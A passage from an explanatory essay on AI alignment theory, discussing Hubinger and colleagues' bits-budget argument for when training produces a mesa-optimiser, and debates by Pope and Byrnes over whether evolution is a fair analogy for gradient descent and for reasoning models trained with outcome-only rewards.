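This role for variety is central to the argument of *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019). A mesa-optimiser is a trained model that itself searches for good actions. An induction head only matches and copies, so it is not a mesa-optimiser, but the argument concerns a more general choice between working out a solution during training and leaving the model to work it out when given the task.

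Hubinger and colleagues measure the work of finding a solution in bits, where each bit halves the number of candidates. Suppose that training can supply P bits in total, that there are N tasks with nothing in common, and that a learner able to add x bits to each task takes f(x) bits to build. Each task then gets

(P − f(x))/N + x.

To take invented numbers, let P be 10,000 and let a learner that adds 100 bits per task take 2,000 bits to build:

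| Number of tasks | Bits per task without a learner | Bits per task with a learner |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 900 |
| 20 | 500 | 500 |
| 50 | 200 | 260 |

Building the learner is worthwhile when there are more than 20 tasks, because training has to divide its work among them, while the learner can apply all 100 bits to each one. This argument applies to both selection and gradient descent, so it is a better basis for comparing them than the history of one species. The model is very simple, though, and leaves out the structure that real tasks share. Because of that structure, work on one task often helps with another, and a learner is also easier to build.

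Hubinger and colleagues add that a good learner may be hard to reach even when it would be useful. Selection and gradient descent both search locally, and much of a learning algorithm may have to be in place before performance improves. This is a reason to expect either outer loop to plateau before learning appears.

They also point out that the analogy is weakened because evolution shapes the brain only through DNA, which favours compact solutions such as a general ability to learn, while gradient descent sets each weight directly, without this bottleneck. This agrees with Byrnes's point about the size of the genome, and it suggests that networks memorise more than animals do.

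A later reply to Pope is that developers have brought back something like a lifetime by training language models to reason at length before answering, often with a reward that depends only on the final answer. The model may write thousands of tokens, get one score, and begin the next problem without that text. This is closer to Pope's conditions than ordinary language-model training is, and a right-or-wrong score carries at most one bit per attempt, much like survival.

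But the outer loop can still use what happened in between. Reinforcement learning can make every token of a successful attempt more likely, whereas genes don't record what an animal did before it had offspring. The model also keeps its weights from one problem to the next, rather than starting over as a newborn animal does. The difference in scale is still large too. If each token counts as one inner step, an attempt of 10,000 tokens has about 120,000 times fewer inner steps than the 20 years in Pope's estimate.

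Byrnes later based the argument on supervision rather than lifetimes. In *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* (2025), Byrnes still considers human evolution a poor analogy for the development of human-level AI. *A Lens on the Sharp Left Turn* summarises the proposed substitute, in which an intelligent designer called Ev sets up humanity's starting conditions and then stays away for 100,000 years. This version depends on how long learning continues without feedback, whether or not anyone dies. Long reasoning with a reward only at the end resembles Ev's absence on a small scale, and feedback on the intermediate steps would weaken the resemblance.
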